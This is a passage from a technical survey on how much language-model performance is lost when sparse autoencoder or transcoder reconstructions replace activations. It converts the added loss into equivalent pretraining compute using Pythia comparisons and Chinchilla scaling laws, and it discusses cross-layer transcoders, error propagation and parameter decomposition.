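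*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the GPT-4 result a year later to illustrate how much splicing in an SAE can damage a model. Delisle and Tan's more recent measurements on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are in nats. Converting them to pretraining compute requires either a set of smaller models or a scaling law.

### Reading the loss off a family of smaller models

The more direct method requires a family of models that differ in size but share a design, a tokenizer and training data. The researcher measures every model's loss on the same text, splices the reconstruction into the largest model, and looks for a smaller model whose loss matches that of the spliced model. The compute-equivalent fraction is the smaller model's training compute divided by the largest model's. For GPT-4, OpenAI had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup.

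Pythia is a public family of language models of different sizes. Splicing sparse-autoencoder reconstructions into Pythia-6.9B raises its loss from 2.967 to 3.205 nats, slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B's 3.190. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, an approximation that *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also uses. Both models were trained on about the same number of tokens, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size, and $1.4/6.9$ is about 0.20. The spliced model's loss therefore corresponds to roughly 20% of the compute used to pretrain Pythia-6.9B. This estimate is calculated from Delisle and Tan's table; they didn't make the conversion themselves.

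The same table shows how the value of a nat changes with the strength of the model. Between two neighboring sizes, assume that the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Then a rise of 0.1 nats corresponds to the following cuts:

| Models compared | Difference in loss (nats) | Compute left after a rise of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-70M | 0.587 | 87% |
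| Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-160M | 0.763 | 75% |
| Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.223 | 49% |

(The top row is the roughest, because the 70M model's training data had duplicates removed.)

Pythia-6.9B keeps the equivalent of only 20% of its pretraining compute because splicing in the autoencoder raised its loss unusually sharply, by more than twice as much as in Pythia-1.4B, and because each nat of added loss corresponds to more compute in a model of its size. Had its loss risen by 0.108 nats, as in Pythia-1.4B, it would have kept at most about 46%. The same increase leaves Pythia-1.4B with between 46% and 74%. The 20% figure may not be typical of Pythia-6.9B if the large increase in loss is peculiar to this one autoencoder.

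In Pythia-6.9B, Delisle and Tan's bypass of the dominant direction reduces the loss added by splicing by about a tenth, from 0.238 to 0.213 nats. This gain is small relative to the loss that remains, and it raises the model's equivalent pretraining compute from about 19% to about 21% of the original.

The compute-equivalent fraction was twice as high for Pythia-6.9B as for GPT-4, although Pythia's dictionary was about a thousand times smaller. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the sites and texts differ, but the table would lead one to expect a difference in this direction, since a weaker model has less performance to lose. For the same reason, the fraction is a poor way to compare autoencoders trained on different models.

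For other model families, we can only set rough limits. With the sparse-autoencoder reconstruction spliced in, Gemma-2-9B has a loss of 2.965 nats, still clearly better than Gemma-2-2B's 3.107. But Google trained the two models on different amounts of data, so we can't calculate a compute ratio from their sizes alone.

### Inverting a scaling law

Where no matched family exists, a scaling law can stand in for it. The usual one is the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models and named after the model they then built with it:

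$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms sum to the reducible loss, $R$.

For a given compute budget $C \approx 6ND$, some split between size and data gives the lowest loss. The best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Putting these into the law makes both terms fall at the same rate, so

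$$R \propto C^{-b}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A model trained with a fraction $f$ of the compute then has reducible loss $R f^{-b}$. The spliced model's is $R$ plus the splice cost $c$. Setting the two equal gives

$$f = \left(1 + \frac{c}{R}\right)^{-1/b}$$

The constants printed in the 2022 paper give $b = 0.154$. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, $R$ is about 0.25 nats. If a splice adds 0.1 nats, the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with $1.4^{-6.5}$, or about 11%, of Chinchilla's compute.

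Those constants need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and fitted the law again. They found that the published constants fit the points badly. The paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the exponent applies to hundreds of billions of tokens, and the original optimizer had stopped before reaching the best fit. DeepMind's team confirmed the optimizer problem. The refit gives a higher irreducible loss, and so a smaller $R$:

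| Constants | $R$ for Chinchilla (nats) | $b$ | Compute left at 0.05 nats | Compute left at 0.1 nats | Cost that leaves half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 0.25 | 0.154 | 30% | 11% | 0.028 nats |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.23 | 0.155 | 28% | 9% | 0.026 nats |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.178 | 21% | 6% | 0.021 nats |

(The fractions are calculations from the published constants.)

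The curve is steep under all three sets of constants. Keeping half of Chinchilla's compute would require a splice that raises the loss by less than 0.03 nats. The smallest increase from any of Delisle and Tan's nine standard autoencoders on their own models was several times larger. On the refitted curve, keeping 90% would require an increase of about 0.003 nats.

Under this formula, a better model loses a larger share of its pretraining compute to the same increase in loss. When $c$ is small compared with $R$, the fraction of compute left is close to $e^{-c/(bR)}$, and $R$ shrinks as the model improves. On the refitted curve, an increase of 0.1 nats leaves 38% for a model trained with a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, 25% for one trained with a hundredth, 6% for Chinchilla, and less than 1% for a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. To keep the fraction steady as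 models improve, the increase in loss from splicing in an autoencoder has to keep falling.

### How far to trust the curve

The percentages for Chinchilla are less certain than they look. The models used in the original fit had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so the value of $R$ for a model with 70 billion parameters is an extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of $E$ at 0.03 nats, nearly a fifth of $R$. Moving $E$ by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 4% to 9% instead of 6%, if Chinchilla's total loss and the exponent are held fixed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) decoded 115 points from the original figure again and, like the refit, found that the 2022 paper had greatly overstated the precision of its exponents.

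Extrapolating much further is less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of that spread came from poor optimization, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

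This is a smaller problem for converting the loss added by splicing than for forecasting, because the conversion compares a trained model with a weaker one. If both lie within the range of the original runs, every curve that fits those runs well will give a similar fraction, even if the values of $E$ and $b$ differ between curves. The estimate is less reliable when the trained model lies beyond that range, as Chinchilla does.

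A single power law may also fit the largest models poorly. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits cross-entropy into three components and reports that only one, error-entropy, falls as a power law with model size. Error-entropy makes up most of the loss in small models but a shrinking share in large ones, so the total loss eventually stops following a power law. If so, the conversion is least reliable for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to audit.

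The constants also depend on the tokenizer and the text collection. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so losses in nats per token aren't comparable between tokenizers. The choice of text matters too. For Pythia models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same data, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a gap of 0.135 nats, but Delisle and Tan measured 0.223 on Wikipedia. Splicing the reconstructions into Pythia-6.9B raises its loss by 0.238 nats. With the number of tokens held fixed, the Chinchilla law equates this increase to keeping 9% of the pretraining compute, while a comparison with smaller Pythia models gives about 19%. The comparison within the Pythia family is more trustworthy here because it uses the same text for every loss.

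The estimate also depends on which weaker model is used for comparison. The Pythia comparison keeps the data fixed and shrinks the model, while the formula above shrinks both in the best proportion. Under the refitted law, a splice that adds 0.1 nats of loss to Chinchilla makes it equivalent to a model trained with 10% of its compute if the number of tokens stays fixed, and 6% if both can change. The gap could be much wider for recent small models, which developers often train on far more data than is efficient because small models take less compute to run. Even without a splice, a model with the best split of size and data could match such a model's loss with less training compute, so the fair comparison is with a weaker model trained by the same recipe.

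### The debate over which measure to use

Interpretability researchers have debated these measures online, mostly over whether converting to compute is worth the effort. The conversion requires the losses of smaller models or a precise scaling law, which an autoencoder's training run doesn't provide. Supporters replied that training small models takes little compute compared with training the large one under study, and that many model families already include them. That argument holds for Pythia but less well for most open models, whose sizes often differ in training data as well as parameters.

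Some researchers objected that the compute-equivalent fraction can't be compared between places in a network. Replacing one attention layer's output usually raises the loss only a little, replacing an MLP layer's output raises it more, and replacing the residual stream raises it most. A fraction of 50% at an attention layer could therefore reflect a worse reconstruction than 10% in the residual stream. Loss recovered partly adjusts for this, because deleting an attention layer's output also does less damage. But any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, since different parts of a network carry different amounts of information. One could also rescale the compute measure against deletion, as loss recovered rescales nats. Measuring how much capability a splice removes doesn't require this adjustment, because a small rise in loss means little capability was lost, wherever the splice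 is.

KL divergence has the same weakness as the rise in loss, so using it doesn't remove the need to convert to pretraining compute. Most tokens are fairly easy to predict, and a strong model could lose much of its specialized machinery and still predict them correctly. An equal divergence in GPT-2 and GPT-4 could mean that far more of GPT-4's internal structure is gone.

People disagree more sharply about whether performance on all text matters. Someone using an autoencoder to explain one behavior, such as how a model solves a type of programming problem, needs the features involved in that behavior and may not care about the rest. On this view, an autoencoder can be useful even if splicing it into the model raises the loss to that of a model trained with far less compute. Defenders of the compute measure partly agreed. If GPT-3.5 scored half as well as GPT-4 on some task, and a readable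 account of GPT-4 preserved 80% of GPT-4's score, the account would have captured something that GPT-3.5 lacks, whatever the loss on general text. But they expected 80% of a task score to be much harder to preserve than 80% of the loss on web text, because a model can fail a task by getting any one of several steps wrong.

Some also suggested that the abilities most relevant to safety might appear abruptly from one generation of models to the next. In that case, a spliced new model could have a loss as high as the old model's and still have the new ability, so the autoencoder's explanation would cover it. Nobody in the discussion had evidence for this, and it's just as easy to imagine that a new ability would depend on rare features that the autoencoder drops first.

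Both possibilities arise because models with the same average loss can differ in skill. A smaller GPT-4 trained with less compute would be weaker in the ways small models usually are, whereas splicing a reconstruction into GPT-4 removes whatever the dictionary misses. The two models' errors can therefore fall on quite different tokens, and the average loss doesn't show which errors matter.

Loss recovered can be a poor guide to how well a model performs tasks. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on five middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that reads both images and text, using images paired with captions. The dictionaries had about 32,000 features, with only five active on an average token. On held-out captions, loss recovered was close to the figures for text-only models. They then tested the spliced model on three multiple-choice benchmarks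 about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the image tokens' activations, but it fell almost to chance when they replaced every token's activations, and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

Rajaram and colleagues thought the collapse probably happened because the autoencoders had learned from captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks contained harder questions in another format. So the collapse doesn't show that every splice ruins a model's skills. But a compute-equivalent fraction calculated from the caption loss would not have revealed it, and neither did loss recovered, because the problem was the choice of text. Researchers can catch such failures by testing the spliced model on the tasks they care about, and can talk to it to find out what has gone wrong.

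## Replacing every MLP layer at once

A model trained to be sparse from the start is sparse at every layer, whereas splicing a reconstruction into one layer of a dense model leaves the other layers dense. The performance lost from a single splice therefore understates how much would be lost by making the whole model readable. It is fairer to compare the sparse model with a dense model whose MLP layers have all been replaced by sparse substitutes.

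Replacing every MLP layer in a four-layer language model raised the loss by 0.18 to 3.5 nats per token, depending on how the researchers trained and tested the substitutes. In an 18-layer model, a version with every MLP layer replaced chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

### Building the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models at Anthropic from cross-layer transcoders. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes feature activations $a^\ell$ at each layer and predicts the MLP output as

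$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU keeps scores above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The sum runs over the current layer and all earlier ones because each feature has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. Ordinary per-layer transcoders keep only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. As with a single transcoder, the training loss combines an error and a sparsity penalty, here summed over the layers.

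The extra decoders make a CLT large. A CLT for a model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes about $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or 210 hours on one H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours. The splice cost doesn't include this compute, which the post-hoc route needs in addition to pretraining. For the same training compute, though, CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders, because they needed fewer features in total.

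CLTs also give shorter explanations. Models often strengthen the same information at one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT reduced the chain to features at layer 1. The shorter chain is easier to read, but if the original model does work in several steps, the CLT hides them.

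Replacing the MLPs still leaves much of the model dense. The attention heads keep their full weight matrices, and the normalization steps, which rescale the residual stream before each layer, are unchanged. This matters when the behavior being studied depends on attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their method traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. It couldn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. Weight-sparse training makes the attention matrices sparse too. A dense model with all its MLPs replaced is therefore still less sparse than a weight-sparse one, and comparing the two favors the post-hoc route.

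### Full and local replacement models

A full replacement model runs without the original MLPs. The substitute for the first MLP writes its output into the residual stream, and every later component receives the result, including any errors.

A local replacement model is built for a single prompt. Researchers run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization factors and the output of every MLP. In the replacement model, they fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values and add back the reconstruction error, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, at each layer and token.

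Every layer now outputs exactly what it did in the original model, so the final prediction is also the same. This would be true of any CLT, even one that returned zero everywhere, because the error terms would then supply the full MLP outputs. The exact match therefore doesn't measure how much worse the model predicts when the CLT's reconstructions are used without error terms.

The local model is useful for tracing how one feature influences another, with the errors shown as separate, unexplained inputs. Ameisen and colleagues checked these traces by applying the same perturbations to the local model and the original. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was about 0.4, and the responses differed more in later layers.

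### Matching the top prediction half the time

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to replace all 17 MLP layers of an 18-layer research model. Their CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. The largest averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With this CLT in place, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

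The prompts were short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. The team kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy tokens. Because the original model was correct on every prompt kept, it scores 100%, and the replacement's 50% match rate is also its accuracy.

That doesn't mean the replacement has lost half of the model's ability, because the tokens tested were ones the original got right but wasn't sure about. Some were lucky guesses, and a different model of equal quality would miss some of them too. The match rate could be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy, or lower on tokens where the original is wrong and several candidates are nearly tied. It also can't be converted into nats or compute, because it doesn't measure how much probability the right token lost.

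The MLP layers of larger models may be harder to replace. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the error for the 18-layer model, even though it used 235 active features per token.

Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT only on activations from the original model. In the full replacement model, it receives activations altered by its own earlier errors, which it was not trained on. This may explain why an error of 11.5% in the MLP outputs is enough to change half of the predictions.

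### Three ways to test the same transcoders

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how much these passed-on errors matter. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and a loss of 2.71 nats per token on text from the Pile. They compared three test protocols:

- Single-layer: replace one MLP, leave the others alone, and average the result over the layers.
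- Clean-input: replace every MLP, but let each transcoder read the residual stream from a separate run of the original model.
- Error-propagating: replace every MLP, and let each transcoder read the residual stream that the replacement model has produced.

A simplified case with two MLP layers and no attention shows why the results differ. Let $x$ be the original residual stream entering the second MLP, and $\delta$ the error that the first transcoder has left in it. After the second transcoder, the stream differs from the original by

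$$\underbrace{\delta}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{\text{TC}(x) - \text{MLP}(x)}_{\text{the transcoder's own error}} + \underbrace{\text{TC}(x + \delta) - \text{TC}(x)}_{\text{reaction to the inherited error}}$$

A single-layer test of the second transcoder measures only its own error. The clean-input protocol adds the inherited error, and the error-propagating protocol also adds the second transcoder's reaction to that inherited error. This reaction can be large in a sparse network, because a small change in the input can push one feature below its threshold and another above it. With perfect transcoders, all of these errors would be zero and the three protocols would agree.

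Only the error-propagating protocol tests a model that can run without the original, so its result is the right one to compare with a natively sparse model's.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate transcoders for each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. They trained these transcoders to keep the model's final predictions close to the original's, rather than to copy each layer's activations, which is the usual goal. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats per token, for per-layer transcoders.

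| Protocol used in training | Tested with the same protocol | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four layers replaced |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |

For transcoders trained one layer at a time, the increases in loss from replacing each MLP layer roughly add up. Four times the single-layer increase is 0.52 to 0.76 nats, and replacing all four layers at once raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 nats.

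With every MLP replaced, transcoders trained on clean inputs gave the smallest rise in loss when they were also evaluated on clean inputs, but they raised the loss by about 3 nats when they ran on their own output. Reporting only the clean-input figure would be very misleading about how well the replacement model runs alone.

The transcoders trained with errors passed on did several times worse when given clean inputs, which ought to be easier. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that each transcoder had learned to compensate for the errors of the ones before it, instead of copying its own MLP. CLTs showed the same pattern. The replacement models that lost the least performance when running alone were therefore poorer descriptions of the original's layers. Someone who wants a usable sparse model might accept that, but an auditor who wants to know how the original works probably shouldn't.

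Even these protocols cover only a few of the possible mixtures of real and sparse layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that a model with $L$ layers has $2^L$ of them, which is 16 for four layers and 131,072 for 17. The paper's training method covers some of these with a bridging loss, which runs the input through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and penalizes any change in the predictions. It does this for a switch at every layer, in both directions.

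### Errors in deeper networks

Errors can't build up much over four layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text labels. They trained transcoders on the original model's activations, with 128 active features per layer, and during testing let each layer's errors carry into the next. They also tested replacing only the later layers, which shows where the lost accuracy comes from. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on two standard image sets.

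| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 61.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Last 2 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Last 5 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Last 9 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| All 12 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing the last five MLPs did almost no damage, and nearly all of the loss came from replacing the earlier ones. An error in an early layer passes through more substitutes before it reaches the output. The CLT explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs, yet using it to replace every MLP lowered the score by more than ten percentage points on both sets. CLTs also did slightly worse than per-layer transcoders at full replacement, the opposite of Anthropic's result for language, so the advantage of CLTs may not be general.

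Accuracy on images can't be converted into nats, but *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports a loss for a version of Pythia-410M adapted to predict cell types from biological data. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder raised the validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63, and removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. Loss recovered is therefore 79%, even though the typical probability of the right token fell to about a ninth of its original value. The rise averages only 0.09 nats for each of the model's 24 layers, which shows how modest losses at each layer can add up to a large one. The data are so unlike ordinary text that the total is a poor guide to other language models.

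### Decomposing the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues ran these tests mainly to compare transcoders with a rival method of their own, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). A transcoder learns a new function that imitates an MLP. VPD keeps the original network and splits each of its weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. On each token it then tries to switch most of them off:

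$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Each subcomponent is the product of two vectors, $U_c$ and $V_c$. A separate network assigns it an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for the current token, and the mask $m_c$ sets how much of it stays on. A subcomponent has to stay fully on if $g_c$ is 1. If $g_c$ is 0, the method treats it as unused, so removing any amount of it should leave the prediction unchanged. Training tests this with random masks and with masks an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible.

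VPD can decompose attention matrices as well as MLPs, whereas transcoders leave attention dense. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to split 24 matrices in the 67-million-parameter model into subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever used, and an average of 205 were active on each token.

At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to copy each layer's activations. This held for three ways of counting the active parts. The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final predictions, as VPD is. With clean inputs, for example, per-layer transcoders with 16 active features added 0.23 nats to the loss, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

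VPD was consistent, adding 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols, while transcoders did 3 to 20 times worse under a protocol they hadn't trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this consistency to the varied masks used in training and to the masked model still being made of pieces of the original weights. Another possible reason is that the network that assigns importance is designed to take the original model's activations as input. If it did so in every test, errors passed on from earlier layers never affected which subcomponents stayed on, whereas they did affect which transcoder features were active.

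This design also means that the masked model can't run without the original. The importance network uses the whole passage, including later tokens. Its listed dimensions imply over 400 million weights, about six times as many as the model it helps to explain. So VPD's loss isn't quite the loss of a standalone sparse model.

The evidence that the switched-off parts are unused is also mixed. A search for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents reached a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness to such removals is necessary, because an optimizer can exploit meaningless noise in parts that really are inactive, but they say they achieved less robustness than they would like.

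Other comparisons are also mixed. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from a small dictionary of per-layer transcoder features to a larger one, 57% of the features had more than one match, which suggests that single features had split into several. A similar comparison for VPD gave 2.7%. But the features of conventionally trained transcoders were more repeatable across two random starts, with an average best-match similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the vectors in VPD.

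### The cost in pretraining compute

Bushnaq and colleagues also converted VPD's loss into compute by looking for the point in the original model's training where its loss matched the masked model's.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss (nats) | Rise (nats) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Random partial masks | 2.84 | 0.13 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 12% |
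| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8% |

The same curve gives a rough conversion for the transcoders. The best per-layer transcoders with errors passed on added 0.32 nats, which corresponds to slightly less than 8% of the pretraining compute. The best with clean inputs added 0.18 nats, or about 18% if one interpolates between the rows. The transcoders that added around 3 nats are far off the end of the table. (Bushnaq and colleagues didn't convert the transcoder figures themselves.)

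These conversions are approximate. With every subcomponent of non-zero importance left on, VPD added 0.23 nats in this table but 0.32 to 0.42 in the protocol comparison, so the two experiments must have differed in some way.

The percentages are also hard to compare with those for other models. For Pythia-160M, a comparison with a smaller model suggested that a 0.1-nat rise in loss is equivalent to training with 87% of the compute. Here a rise of 0.13 nats is equivalent to training with only 27%. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and shortened its training. A small model improves very slowly towards the end of a long training run, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a much shorter run.

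They compared their 8–27% favorably with the 10% for GPT-4, since VPD decomposes a whole model and the GPT-4 autoencoder replaced activations at only one layer. But the same rise in loss cancels more compute in a stronger model, so the comparison favors the tiny model. Measuring along a single training run probably makes the tiny model look worse, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Replacement scores and open transcoder suites

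Researchers who release transcoders often report a replacement score, which is easy to mistake for the performance of the replacement model. The score comes from an attribution graph, a map of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting table of connections, the total influence along paths of every length is

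$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

All influence on the output starts at either the prompt tokens or a reconstruction error. The replacement score is the share that starts at the tokens. The related completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained.

A high replacement score doesn't mean that the loss is low, because the score is computed from a graph of the local replacement model. That model has the errors added back, so its features receive the original model's activations and its prediction always matches the original's. The score also weights contributions only by size, but the damage to a prediction depends on their direction too.

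Shorter paths also raise the replacement score. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 64% of the influence traces back to the prompt after two steps, but only 41% after four. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT and per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. CLTs shorten paths by design, so part of their advantage on the replacement score may not come from more accurate predictions.

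*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction and evaluates the replacement model separately by its KL divergence and top-prediction accuracy. In its tests, transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as substitutes built from the model's own neurons, but led to a much higher KL divergence when they replaced every MLP.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The same CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. None of these scores can be converted into nats, or therefore into compute, so we can't use them to work out how much performance a model loses when open transcoders replace its MLP layers.

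*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is probably the largest open suite of transcoders. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These are skip-transcoders, which add a dense linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so the replacement isn't entirely sparse. Converting the performance they lose into compute would require measuring the loss with every layer's transcoder running at once and each layer's errors passed on to the next. Adding up single-layer losses instead wouldn't be safe, as the results from the four-layer model show.

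The conversion would also need a suitable set of weaker models. The Gemma 3 family has the same drawback as Gemma 2, because Google trained the different sizes on different amounts of data. The available data aren't enough to calculate a compute-equivalent fraction for Gemma Scope 2 or the open CLTs. The only all-layer figures on ordinary text that can be converted, even roughly, come from a four-layer model.

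## Reducing the loss without training a new model

Briefly fine-tuning either the sparse autoencoder or the language model around it removes 20–55% of the loss added by splicing in the autoencoder. A larger dictionary also helps, but the gains shrink quickly. Under the best-known scaling law, a sizable reconstruction error would remain however large the dictionary became.

The simplest methods change only the dictionary. Others replace parts of the model or adjust its weights, which can lower the loss further but makes it less clear whether the explanation still applies to the original model. (Building bridges between a dense model and a weight-sparse one is a different approach, because someone has to train the sparse model first.)

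### A larger or less sparse dictionary

Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders depended on $n$, the number of features in the dictionary, and $k$, the number active on each token. They fitted this law:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so it is essentially the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so if the law holds at every size, no dictionary can bring $L$ below it.

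Take 32 active features and a dictionary of $2^{24}$, or about 16 million. Then $\ln k$ is 3.47 and $\ln n$ is 16.64, and the law gives

$$L = e^{-2.30} + e^{-1.61} \approx 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$$

Two-thirds of the error would therefore remain at any width. The other third shrinks slowly, in proportion to $n^{-0.163}$ with 32 active features, so doubling the dictionary cuts it by 11%. Halving it would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion, and would lower the total error only from 0.30 to 0.25. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 autoencoders, so if that trend continued, the larger dictionary would need about 16 times as many tokens.

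The same law gives the following errors for other settings:

| Active features | 131,000 in dictionary | 1 million | 16 million | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Allowing more active features takes less compute than enlarging the dictionary to reduce the error. A dictionary of 1 million features with 128 active does slightly better than one of 16 million with 32 active. But anyone reading the explanation has four times as many features to follow on each token, and Gao and colleagues found that simple word patterns described the features less well as $k$, the number of active features, increased. The law applies only when $k$ is small. As $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream, reconstruction becomes trivial and the features stop being sparse.

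Larger language models are harder to reconstruct. Within the GPT-4 family, bigger models needed bigger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

These are errors in the activations, not increases in the language model's loss in nats. But when Gao and colleagues held $k$ fixed and varied only the dictionary size, the loss added by splicing in the reconstructions followed a power law in the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction error has a floor, the added loss probably has one too.

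### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues were unsure whether there should be a floor at all, but adding one made their scaling laws fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress.

The floor is best understood as a prediction about dictionaries that people could realistically train. It can't be a strict mathematical limit because, as they also noted, an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible activation could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, although it would explain nothing.

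*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines the remaining error of autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. It predicted the error's size even better. Large autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones, so the error isn't random noise from training each autoencoder.

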